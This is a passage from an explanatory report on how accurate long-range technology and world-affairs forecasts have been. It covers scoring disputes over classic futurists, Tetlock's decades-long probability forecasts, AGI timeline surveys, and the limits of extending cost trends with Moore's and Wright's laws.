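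Luu objects that Karnofsky's percentages for Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein leave out near misses, which should count as misses. Luu also objects that Arb gave full credit for statements that Luu would not have scored at all. One said only that society "may well" make full use of computers to foster creativity, which could hardly turn out false. Another was a series of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport.

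Even so, Luu accepts that the three writers would score significantly higher than his own set of futurists after he corrected for near misses. He and Karnofsky disagree mostly about how much a loosely correct prediction is worth. Karnofsky wanted to know whether long-range predictions deserve any attention, and a success rate of a third on non-obvious claims would be enough to show that they do. Someone deciding whether to rely on a particular prediction needs more than that, so Luu's strict reading is the better guide for them.

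### One prediction, two verdicts

In 1949 Heinlein predicted that an electronic "brain", running a continent-wide radar network, would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this correct, apparently because aircraft have autopilots and the US Air Force had an airborne command post. A reader objected that Heinlein meant a central computer actively flying the planes. Arb agreed that its score was wrong and changed it to ambiguous, though the reader still considered the prediction a complete miss.

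Heinlein was right if he meant that computers would help to manage air traffic across a continent, but wrong if he meant that they would do the routine work and people would step in only for emergencies, since human controllers still direct aircraft and human pilots still fly them. A scorer could not tell which he meant from the 1949 sentence alone, but his comments from 1980 favour the second reading. He wrote then that the fully automated system still ought to be built, and that computers should handle almost all take-offs and landings.

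Grading a prediction "ambiguous" rather than "wrong" also raises the accuracy percentage, because Karnofsky's method excludes ambiguous predictions from the calculation.

People can also disagree about how many predictions a text contains. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* repeated part of Arb's work with two OpenAI language models from 2024. Spicer gave them a newspaper article by Asimov in which Arb had found 14 predictions. In repeated runs, one model found 6 to 17 predictions and the other found 12 to 17. In a typical run, 10 predictions matched Arb's, and 7 of those received the same score. This overlap does not independently confirm Arb's results, because the model's scores were generally harsher than Arb's and Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring them closer.

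### Vague wording, missing probabilities and missing benchmarks

Hoping for clearer evidence, Muehlhauser commissioned Fye's team to do a follow-up study of long-range forecasts. Mullins completed it in 2018, after preregistering the plan. Muehlhauser found this study hard to learn from too. Most of the obstacles he describes are in the original forecasts, so a better scoring method can't remove them.

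Many forecasts are too vague to check. A forecast from 1964 put "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without a standard for how accurate they had to be. Another put a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. If the internet counts as that store, its arrival could be dated to any of several decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

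Even precise forecasts can be hard to score, because sometimes nobody has recorded the necessary figure, or two good sources disagree. Scoring them only as right or wrong also ignores how close a forecast came. A 1980 forecast put world population at 6.35 billion in 2000, up from 4.1 billion in 1975. The actual figure for 2000 was about 6.1 billion. The forecast was technically wrong, but only by about 4%, and a planner who relied on it would have done well.

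Most old forecasts also lack probabilities, which makes them hard to judge. Someone whose predictions come true half the time was well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence, but badly overconfident if they claimed 90%. Researchers sometimes make this worse by removing qualifications when they tidy up the wording. Kott and Perconti turned statements like "X may be available by 2020 if research goes well" into flat statements that X would be available. They acknowledge that they had to ignore O'Hanlon's long discussion of his uncertainties.

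The lack of a benchmark is just as serious, because a forecaster can score well by predicting only easy things. Kott and Perconti cite a study by Parente and Anderson-Parente that shows how much a benchmark matters. In 1981 forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved right. Someone tossing a coin for each would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the result is probably better than luck.

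A fairer comparison would be with a no-change forecaster, who would have said that none of the 18 developments would happen. We can't work out that forecaster's score from the experts' 13 correct forecasts alone, because it depends on which kind of errors the experts made. If all five errors were developments they expected that never happened, the no-change forecaster would have got 14 right and beaten them. If all five were developments they hadn't expected, the no-change forecaster would have got only 4 right.

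Forecasts with short horizons show the same problem. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* grades its own forecasts for the following twelve months. Over eight editions they scored 57%, with half marks for partial hits, which is only moderately better than the 45% that Kahn and Wiener achieved over 33 years. But a success rate partly depends on how bold the forecaster chose to be, and *Predictions* says it deliberately avoids safe forecasts, because predicting that nothing unusual will happen would score well but be uninformative. The two rates therefore don't show that looking one year ahead is nearly as hard as looking 33 years ahead.

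Muehlhauser also points out that the old forecasters usually had little reason to aim for accuracy. As far as he could tell, the people behind even the most prominent long-range studies never checked them afterward. Forecasters today may know more about judging their own confidence, so the old record may understate how accurate careful forecasters can now be. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking experts precise questions with fixed answers, including some about events 25 years away.

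### The technologies that nobody predicted

All of these scores measure the share of listed predictions that came true. They omit technologies that arrived but that the forecasters had not predicted. Suppose someone in 1986 named ten technologies for 2026 and eight of them arrived, for a score of 80%. If forty other technologies of similar importance also arrived, the forecaster foresaw only 8 of 48, or 17%.

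Kott and Perconti's study scores the predictions forecasters made but not the technologies they missed. They call this perhaps a far more profound limitation than the difficulty of judging individual statements, and say it is common throughout the field. They consider a missed technology as serious as a false prediction, because a country that fails to foresee an important weapon may first meet it in an enemy's hands. None of the 81 statements on their list mentions anything like a smartphone, although by 2018 soldiers in Ukraine were using smartphones to help aim artillery. One of the five works behind the list might have mentioned something similar, but a score based only on the list cannot show whether it did.

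An accuracy score that leaves out missed technologies also rewards caution. Luu reports that the economist Bryan Caplan won all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by betting against people who made dramatic claims. Luu thinks such bets are valuable, but notes that Caplan's method would never predict a big change until it was already very likely. Over forty years, someone who used this method could keep a perfect record without predicting the technologies that mattered most.

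Counting the important technologies that forecasters failed to predict would require a second list, of those that did arrive, drawn up by people who had not seen the forecasts. They would have to decide which technologies are important and whether to count the smartphone as one technology or a dozen. Their decisions would be as open to dispute as Arb's, but without such a list, we can't tell whether even a forecaster who scored 100% missed nearly everything important.

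## Can people put useful probabilities on events decades away?

Old lists of predicted technologies rarely included probabilities. When forecasters do state probabilities, researchers can measure how far off they were, usually with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happened and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it didn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

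Forecasters get the best average score by saying what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance, and says so, can expect to score 0.21. Exaggerating to 100% worsens the expected score to 0.30, because the forecaster scores 1 whenever the event doesn't happen, which they expect 30% of the time.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997, scored in 2022

Very few people have put probabilities on events 25 years away and had them checked. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored one such set in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same question about a similar list, and added 40 questions about whether national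 borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

The groups were small, and just four people in 1988 and 11 in 1997 specialised in nuclear weapons or their spread. Nine of the 1997 group had written about secession, civil war or border disputes. The participants spent only about a minute on each country.

Tetlock chose questions that were difficult but not impossible to forecast. He wanted things that change slowly, with between 5% and 25% of cases changing over 25 years, and he left out countries like Iceland that nobody expected to build a bomb. The table gives the average Brier scores. The no-change forecast gives every event a probability of zero, so its score is the share of events that happened. The base-rate forecast gives every event a probability equal to that share, which is an unfair advantage because nobody could have known the share in advance.

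| Question and horizon | No-change forecast | Base-rate forecast | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

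Across all three horizons, the average error on nuclear weapons was 0.034 for specialists and 0.057 for non-specialists. On borders it was 0.097 for specialists and 0.092 for non-specialists, a difference small enough to be due to chance. As the horizon lengthened, error grew about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

The nuclear specialists did better mainly because they were better at telling likely cases from unlikely ones. They gave an average of 72% to the countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for everyone else. In 1997, one forecaster singled out South Asia and North Korea, and thought North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006.

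Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science matters here. Engineers understand the materials and machinery a country needs to build a bomb much better than political scientists understand why borders move.

Sceptics can reply that the nuclear result depends on three countries. If North Korea's government had collapsed in 2000, the specialists would have looked worse. Tetlock and colleagues answer that the specialists still did better when only the three countries that went nuclear were scored, and also when Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya were added. The second check is fairer, because scoring only the three favours anyone who gave high probabilities to everything. The specialists also raised fewer false alarms. When they gave a country a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists.

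Tetlock and colleagues estimated accuracy at forty years by fitting a curve to the forecasters' errors and extending it. For forecasts about borders, the curve reaches 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, just after fifty years. For nuclear specialists, it stays well below 0.25 for a century. But 0.25 is easy to beat when events are rare, and even the no-change forecast scored 0.12 on nuclear weapons at 25 years. The curve is also fitted to only three horizons, from a period without a major war between the great powers.

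### How a small yearly chance adds up

Anyone who judges a risk over decades has to convert a chance per year into a chance over the whole period. Suppose an event has the same chance f of happening every year, regardless of what happened before. The chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − f, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − f)^T. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore:

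1 − (1 − f)^T

A yearly chance of 1% makes 63.4% over a century and about 33% over forty years.

People often use shortcuts instead. Some add the yearly chances, so 1% a year becomes 40% over forty years, and 3% a year becomes an impossible 120%, when the right answer is about 70%. Adding is nearly right when the yearly chance is tiny. At 0.1% a year, it gives 4% over forty years, and the formula gives 3.9%. Others average the yearly chances, so 1% a year remains 1% however long the period. Others start from an estimate for the next few years and adjust it too little for a longer period, which is called anchoring.

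Tetlock's forecasters were fairly good at keeping their probabilities consistent across different time spans. If someone gave a country a 20% risk over five years and the risk stayed steady, they should have given it 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Actual answers differed from such figures by about 8 percentage points on average. Most people whose five-year figure was 10% or higher gave figures that were too low for the longer periods, as we would expect if they anchored on the first number.

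Rounding caused a different problem, because forecasters could answer only in steps of 10%, and 65% of answers were zero. A yearly chance of 0.5% comes to about 2.5% over five years, which rounds to zero, but over forty years it comes to about 18%. So someone who treats a small chance as zero because it hardly matters this decade can miss a substantial risk over a working lifetime.

The formula holds only if the yearly chance is constant, and for a new technology it usually isn't. If a technology has no chance of arriving for twenty years and a 2% chance in each of the next twenty, the total over forty years is 33%, the same as for a steady 1% a year, but someone planning for the next decade would treat the two cases very differently.

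Putting an average into the formula also gives the wrong answer when the doubt is about whether something is possible at all. Suppose a forecaster thinks a technology is equally likely to be impossible or to have a 2% chance of arriving each year. The average yearly chance is 1%, which the formula turns into about 33% over forty years. The correct figure is about 28%, because there is a 50% chance that the technology is impossible, in which case more time makes no difference.

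The longest forecasts in Tetlock's data date from 1997, when he asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear specialists gave an average of 5% over ten years, 11% over 25, 29% over 50 and 40% over a century. Compounding their ten-year figure gives 12%, 23% and 40% for the longer periods, so their answers are largely consistent. Non-specialists gave 13%, 18%, 30% and 42%, but compounding 13% gives 29%, 50% and 75%. Some of that gap is probably due to anchoring. However, the non-specialists disagreed widely about the ten-year risk, so compounding their average overstates what their individual views imply.

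The specialists scored better than the non-specialists because they had given lower probabilities that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, and nobody did between 1997 and 2022. A single use before 2007 would have reversed that result.

### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were experts in a relevant field or "superforecasters", people with a record of unusual accuracy on short-range questions. The 172 questions covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, with some extending to 2100.

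The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions whose outcomes are now known, and reports that both superforecasters and experts badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Language models also did much better than expected on three standard tests covering competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Across all four results, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

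Better language models drove all four surprises, so together they are weaker evidence than four independent surprises would be. On climate technology the participants expected too much progress, so they did not underestimate change in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Doubling every forecast of progress would have made a participant more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture.

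Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. The median of the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat trend extension.

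Participants also had four months to persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts were more worried than superforecasters about long-run dangers, especially from AI, and that neither group changed the other's views much. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Karger and colleagues think this fits the simple explanation that people look harder for evidence supporting their own view when they don't risk being embarrassed by the outcome soon. The pattern would also fit an honest belief that AI is safe now and will become dangerous later, so it doesn't show on its own that anyone was biased.

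### What the scores imply over forty years

Tetlock's nuclear specialists were ahead at both ten and 25 years, so skill in a field can last over long horizons. The institute can't yet tell from the tournament whether short-run accuracy carries over to forecasts of the risks up to 2100, because nobody knows who is right about those risks. It could compare accuracy only with participants' opinions, and it found almost no correlation, so siding with the better short-run forecasters can't settle the argument about AI risk.

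A forecaster can miss every technology that arrives and still get a good average Brier score, just as they can still get a high percentage of predictions right. Suppose a forecaster in 1986 gave each of forty possible technologies a 0% chance, and two arrived. The forecaster would have missed both, but their average Brier score would be 0.05, as good as the nuclear specialists' score at 25 years.

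For catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which is −ln(f) when the event happens, because it penalizes confident misses much more than the Brier score does. If one person gave 1% and another gave 10% to an event that happened, their Brier scores would be 0.98 and 0.81. Their logarithmic scores would be 4.6 and 2.3, making the first person's score twice as bad. The same argument applies to transformative technologies, which are also rare and damaging to miss.

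Most questions about technology probably fall between the question about bombs and the one about borders. Whether a machine will work is more like the first, and how widely people will use it is more like the second. That would suggest trusting a forty-year probability more when it is about feasibility. The history of supersonic airliners and airships fits this idea, though neither study tested it directly.

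### Dates for human-level AI

Several groups now publish forecast dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do what people can do. These dates are up to several decades away, and the groups define AGI very differently.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition. An AI system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile worker on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May 2026 the institute asked its panel how likely it was that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. If it does happen, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would be by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065.

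The experts' even odds of AGI by 2050 assume that it arrives this century, and they gave that only an 80% chance. The date is easy to misquote without this condition. Multiplying the probabilities gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the even-chance date in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because the medians come from separate answers, but it means the panel thinks AGI within forty years is somewhat more likely than not.

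The AI Impacts survey gives an earlier date for a milestone that sounds harder. AI Impacts published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024. They gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. The corresponding year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

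When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so this date should be no later than the one for machines that could do every task. Portfolio reports that the survey team could not fully explain the gap of 56 years. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that the questions are about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, so slow adoption shouldn't account for the gap. The wording of the question evidently changes what people imagine.

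Survey results also depend on who responds. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers, and about 10% replied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about their field. But the survey team thinks it reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to and probably expect faster progress. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

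Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, has much earlier dates. On 26 July 2026, its list of questions showed October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one. The 2032 question requires a system to pass written tests and show robotic skill, such as assembling a model car. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that this definition is both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind, so AI might transform office work well before it qualifies. But the definition doesn't require long projects or original scientific ideas, so a system could also qualify and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The article adds that Metaculus seems to attract people with an unusual interest in AI.

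| Who answered, and when | What has to happen | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | An affordable product beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, and most panellists agree | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
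| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system passes written, coding and robotic tests | 2032 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system passes an easier set of tests | 2028 |

Newer forecasts mostly give even earlier dates, but they come from smaller or more selected groups. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years. The poll defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is a much lower bar than outperforming top professionals in every occupation.

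The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, tries to date a narrower milestone, the "automated coder". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In August 2026 the group moved its dates slightly earlier. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists a further update from November, whose title gives 2027 as the date of an intelligence explosion, in which AI that improves AI sets off rapidly compounding gains. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that members of the group had moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026.

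### Are these forecasts or opinion polls?

Some critics of the 2022 tournament argue that its long-range numbers are closer to opinion polls than to forecasts. Short-range forecasters can usually start from a base rate and soon learn how accurate they were. People estimating the chance of human extinction by 2100 can do neither. The organisers partly addressed this by asking participants to predict one another's answers, but a person can accurately predict what experts believe even when the experts are wrong.

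The AI dates give the critics more support. A change of wording moved one group's answer by 56 years. A single median can also hide how far people disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. For this reason, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting a range. In an earlier round of the survey, the combined forecasts for tasks and occupations ranged from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103.

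Tetlock and colleagues reply that past accuracy must count for something, because anyone who gives no weight to the forecasters with the best records is claiming to be certain that some abrupt break has made everything they know irrelevant. The Forecasting Research Institute states in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that its AI panel aims to replace overconfident claims with precise predictions. Unlike opinions, precise predictions can be scored as they fall due.

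Some of the panel's forecasts can nearly be checked already. In spring 2026 its experts predicted the longest software task that an AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, the research organisation METR had measured a new model at 3.1 hours. The experts may again have underestimated AI.

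For now, the critics are mostly right about the forty-year probabilities, which record what informed people believe and have not been scored against outcomes. The probabilities are still useful because they let readers check whether a person's beliefs are consistent and see how fast those beliefs change. The panel's experts gave an average of 35% to AI mattering at least as much by 2040 as farming did. Anyone who plans as though the economy of 2066 will be a larger version of today's is therefore assuming that a substantial minority view among the people who study the subject is wrong.

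The next tournament questions will be resolved in 2030, which will test forecasts made only eight years ahead. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written at length about machine superintelligence, will have affirmed that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he affirms it, their Brier scores will be about 0.98 and 0.83. If he doesn't, both will be close to zero.

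## When can a trend be extended for decades?

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. The questions scored so far resolved within about three years, and a rule that works over three years can fail badly over forty. Researchers have measured how quickly trend forecasts get worse as the time span grows by testing two simple laws of technological progress against old cost records.

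### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, observed that the number of components on the most advanced chips was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more generally, for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost after t years = cost today × e^(μt)

The number μ is called the drift, and it is negative when costs fall. With a drift of −0.10, each year's cost is about 90.5% of the previous year's. Time is the only input, so the formula gives the same forecast however much of the product people make.

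Wright's law replaces time with experience. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright found in 1936 that aeroplanes became cheaper as factories built more of them. In its general form:

cost = a × Q^(−b)

Here Q is the total number of units ever made, and a and b are constants for each technology. Every doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) put b at 0.38 for solar modules, the panels in a solar power system, so their cost fell by about 23% with each doubling of cumulative production.

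*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas for forecasting costs, including Wright's law and Moore's law, on 62 technologies such as transistors, chemicals and beer, each with between 10 and 39 years of data. The researchers fitted each formula to the data up to a past date and compared its forecasts with later costs. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law came close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so accuracy depended far more on the technology being forecast than on the formula used.

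The two laws nearly tied because production tends to grow exponentially. If Q grows in proportion to e^(rt), then under Wright's law cost changes in proportion to e^(−brt), which is Moore's law with a drift of −br. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimated r at 0.318. With b at 0.38, the drift is −0.121, the same as they found from cost and time alone.

These tests also favored Wright's law, because the researchers gave it the true figures for later production. A forecaster has to predict production too, and over forty years that may be the harder task. A value of 0.318 for r means growth of about 37% a year, which would multiply the cumulative production of solar modules by more than 300,000 in forty years. The world had installed roughly two terawatts of solar power by the end of 2024. At today's efficiency, 300,000 times as many panels would cover the Earth's surface several times.

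Production growth must therefore slow down, and the two laws will then give different forecasts. Suppose an industry has made 100 units so far and goes on making 30 a year. After forty years the total is 1,300, which is only 3.7 doublings. If cost falls by 23% with each doubling, Wright's law predicts a total fall of about 62%. Moore's law with a drift of −0.10 predicts a fall of about 98%.

Which law is right matters to governments, because under Wright's law they can make a technology cheaper by paying people to build more of it. Lafond and colleagues caution that the correlation between production and cost is well established but the causal relationship is not. Part of the correlation probably arises because people buy more of a product when its price falls.

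### Why the uncertainty widens

A forecast of a technology's future cost is of little use without a range around it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide the range should be by treating Moore's law as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of cost changes by the drift μ plus a random shock with standard deviation s. Taking logarithms turns a constant percentage fall into a constant step.

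The forecaster doesn't know μ, and estimates it as the average yearly step over the past m years. The forecast for T years ahead is T of these average steps. It can go wrong in two ways:

- **Future shocks.** Over T years, T new shocks accumulate. Each has variance s², and the variances of independent shocks add up, so together they contribute s²T.
- **The wrong drift.** An average of m noisy steps has variance s²/m. The forecaster repeats any mistake in that average T times, which multiplies its variance by T² and contributes s²T²/m.

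Adding the two gives the variance of the forecast error:

s²(T + T²/m)

The first term is larger for short horizons, and the second is larger once T exceeds m. Someone with twenty years of data who forecasts forty years ahead is therefore uncertain mainly because they don't know the underlying rate of progress, even if that rate never changes.

For a technology with a drift of −0.10, yearly shocks of 0.15 and 20 years of past data, the logarithm of cost should fall by 4 over 40 years. Since e^(−4) is about 1/55, the central forecast is about 1/55 of today's cost. The variance is 0.0225 × (40 + 80) = 2.7, so the standard deviation is 1.64. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations, or 3.22, either side of 4. The logarithm of cost should therefore fall by between 0.78 and 7.22, which puts the final cost between roughly 1/2 and 1/1,400 of today's.

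The table shows the same calculation for a product that costs $100 now.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range | Share of variance from not knowing the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $37 | $12 to $115 | 33% |
| 20 | $14 | $2.10 to $87 | 50% |
| 40 | $1.80 | $0.07 to $46 | 67% |

As the horizon grows, the forecaster becomes more certain that the cost will fall but less certain by how much. At ten years, the forecast range still includes a small rise in cost. At forty years it no longer does, but the highest cost in the range is more than 600 times the lowest. Eighty years of data instead of twenty would narrow the forty-year range to between about 1/6 and 1/530 of today's cost, but few technologies have existed that long in a comparable form.

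Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They used only six years of data for each forecast and looked up to twenty years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. They could explain the difference by assuming that shocks are correlated, so that one disappointing year tends to follow another. With the correlation that best matched their data, the forty-year range in the example runs from about 1.5 times today's cost to 1/4,400 of it, so it now includes a price rise.

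Even this range is probably too narrow. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and left out 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, among them nuclear electricity, crude oil and maize. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known which ones to leave out. The data also came from earlier publications, and people are more likely to publish a cost curve that falls. Finally, the tests stopped at twenty years, so applying the formula at forty means extrapolating the forecast errors as well as the costs.

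### What happened to forecasts of solar costs

Solar power has been the main public test of these methods. A module cost $256 per watt in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. Farmer and Lafond predicted that the price would probably keep falling by about 10% a year, and gave roughly a 5% chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

Their central trend implies a price of about $0.27 in 2024, and their formula gives a 95% range of $0.06 to $1.24. Chinese factories were selling modules for about $0.10 that year, which is $0.07 or $0.08 in 2013 dollars. That is well below the central forecast but within the range.

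Forecasters who relied on judgment expected slower progress. Lafond and colleagues note that the academic and professional literature generally assumed the spread of solar power would slow down, for reasons such as the difficulty of storing electricity for the night. According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extending trends, researchers in 2021 compared expert and trend-based cost forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs. Both kinds of forecast tended to predict that costs would fall more slowly than they did.

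Cost forecasts can also be too optimistic. Across their 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that progress at the longest horizons was slightly slower than the trend predicted. They also cite evidence that for several decades forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. The price of coal has fluctuated over 150 years with no long-term trend. Someone in 1960 who expected the costs of nuclear and solar power to follow the same path because both were new would have been badly wrong about at least one.

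Even a steep, well-documented trend can also be too uncertain to answer a practical question. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error range of 0.4 to 11 cents for the 2030 figure. Coal power cost about 5 cents at the time of the forecast, so the trend couldn't establish whether rooftop solar would be cheaper, even before adding the cost of storing the electricity.

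### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

Moore's law describes growth with no upper limit, and many people reasonably suspect that a real technology will have one. A logistic curve includes a limit, but fitting one usually fails when it would be most useful.

On a logistic curve, the growth rate is r × (1 − y/K), where r is the initial growth rate, y is the current level and K is the ceiling. When y is 1% of K, growth is only 1% slower than it would be with no ceiling.

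That is why the logistic path in the earlier table of growth curves could pass for an exponential at first. It could also pass for a logistic path with a much higher ceiling. The table below sets it beside one with the same start and the same early growth, but a ceiling of a million:

| Year | Ceiling of 100,000 | Ceiling of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,100 | 3,190 |
| 20 | 50,600 | 92,900 |
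| 40 | 99,900 | 991,000 |

An exponential curve and a logistic curve can differ by 3% in year 10 and by a factor of ten in year 40. More careful statistics can't recover information that the early data don't contain. When *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) estimated a logistic ceiling from early and middle data, the range of plausible answers was extremely wide. According to the review *Forecasting* (2020), some forecasters think no estimate of the ceiling is trustworthy until growth has passed its midpoint, and by then the slowdown is already visible.

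The errors also tend to put the ceiling too low. *Forecasting* warns that fitting programs tend to flatten the curve as early and as low as their settings allow, and advises choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. During the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, many amateurs fitted S-curves to the number of infections. By July 2020, the United States had seen a second S-shaped rise, so a ceiling estimated from the first would have been far too low.

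Chips show the same pattern over a longer period. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) measured how many transistors fit on a square millimetre of the densest chips from 1959 to 2013. An exponential fit gives a doubling time of 17 months before 1973 and 33 months afterward. A chain of six S-curves fits the data much better. In each, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at least three, until engineers introduced a new technique.

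The last of Burg and Ausubel's curves levels off at about 10 million transistors per square millimetre, close to where the data ended. They allowed that engineers might overcome this limit. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, announced eleven years after the last data point, hold more than 100 million per square millimetre. Their fit described the past well, but as a forecast it would have been too low by a factor of ten within about a decade.

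A pure exponential has no ceiling, and a fitted logistic curve tends to level off too soon, so forecasters need evidence beyond the trend itself to estimate the ceiling. Sometimes the ceiling is obvious. The share of homes with a refrigerator cannot exceed 100%, for example, which makes S-curves much more useful for predicting how widely people will adopt a product than how good it will become. For performance, the best evidence is usually a physical limit or a count of the techniques that engineers have ready to try next.

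### Sudden jumps

A trend can also break upward. AI Impacts, which ran the surveys of AI researchers, searched history for cases where a technology suddenly leapt ahead of its trend. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. If a record had been improving by one unit a year and a single invention added 120 units, the jump counted as 120 years of progress.

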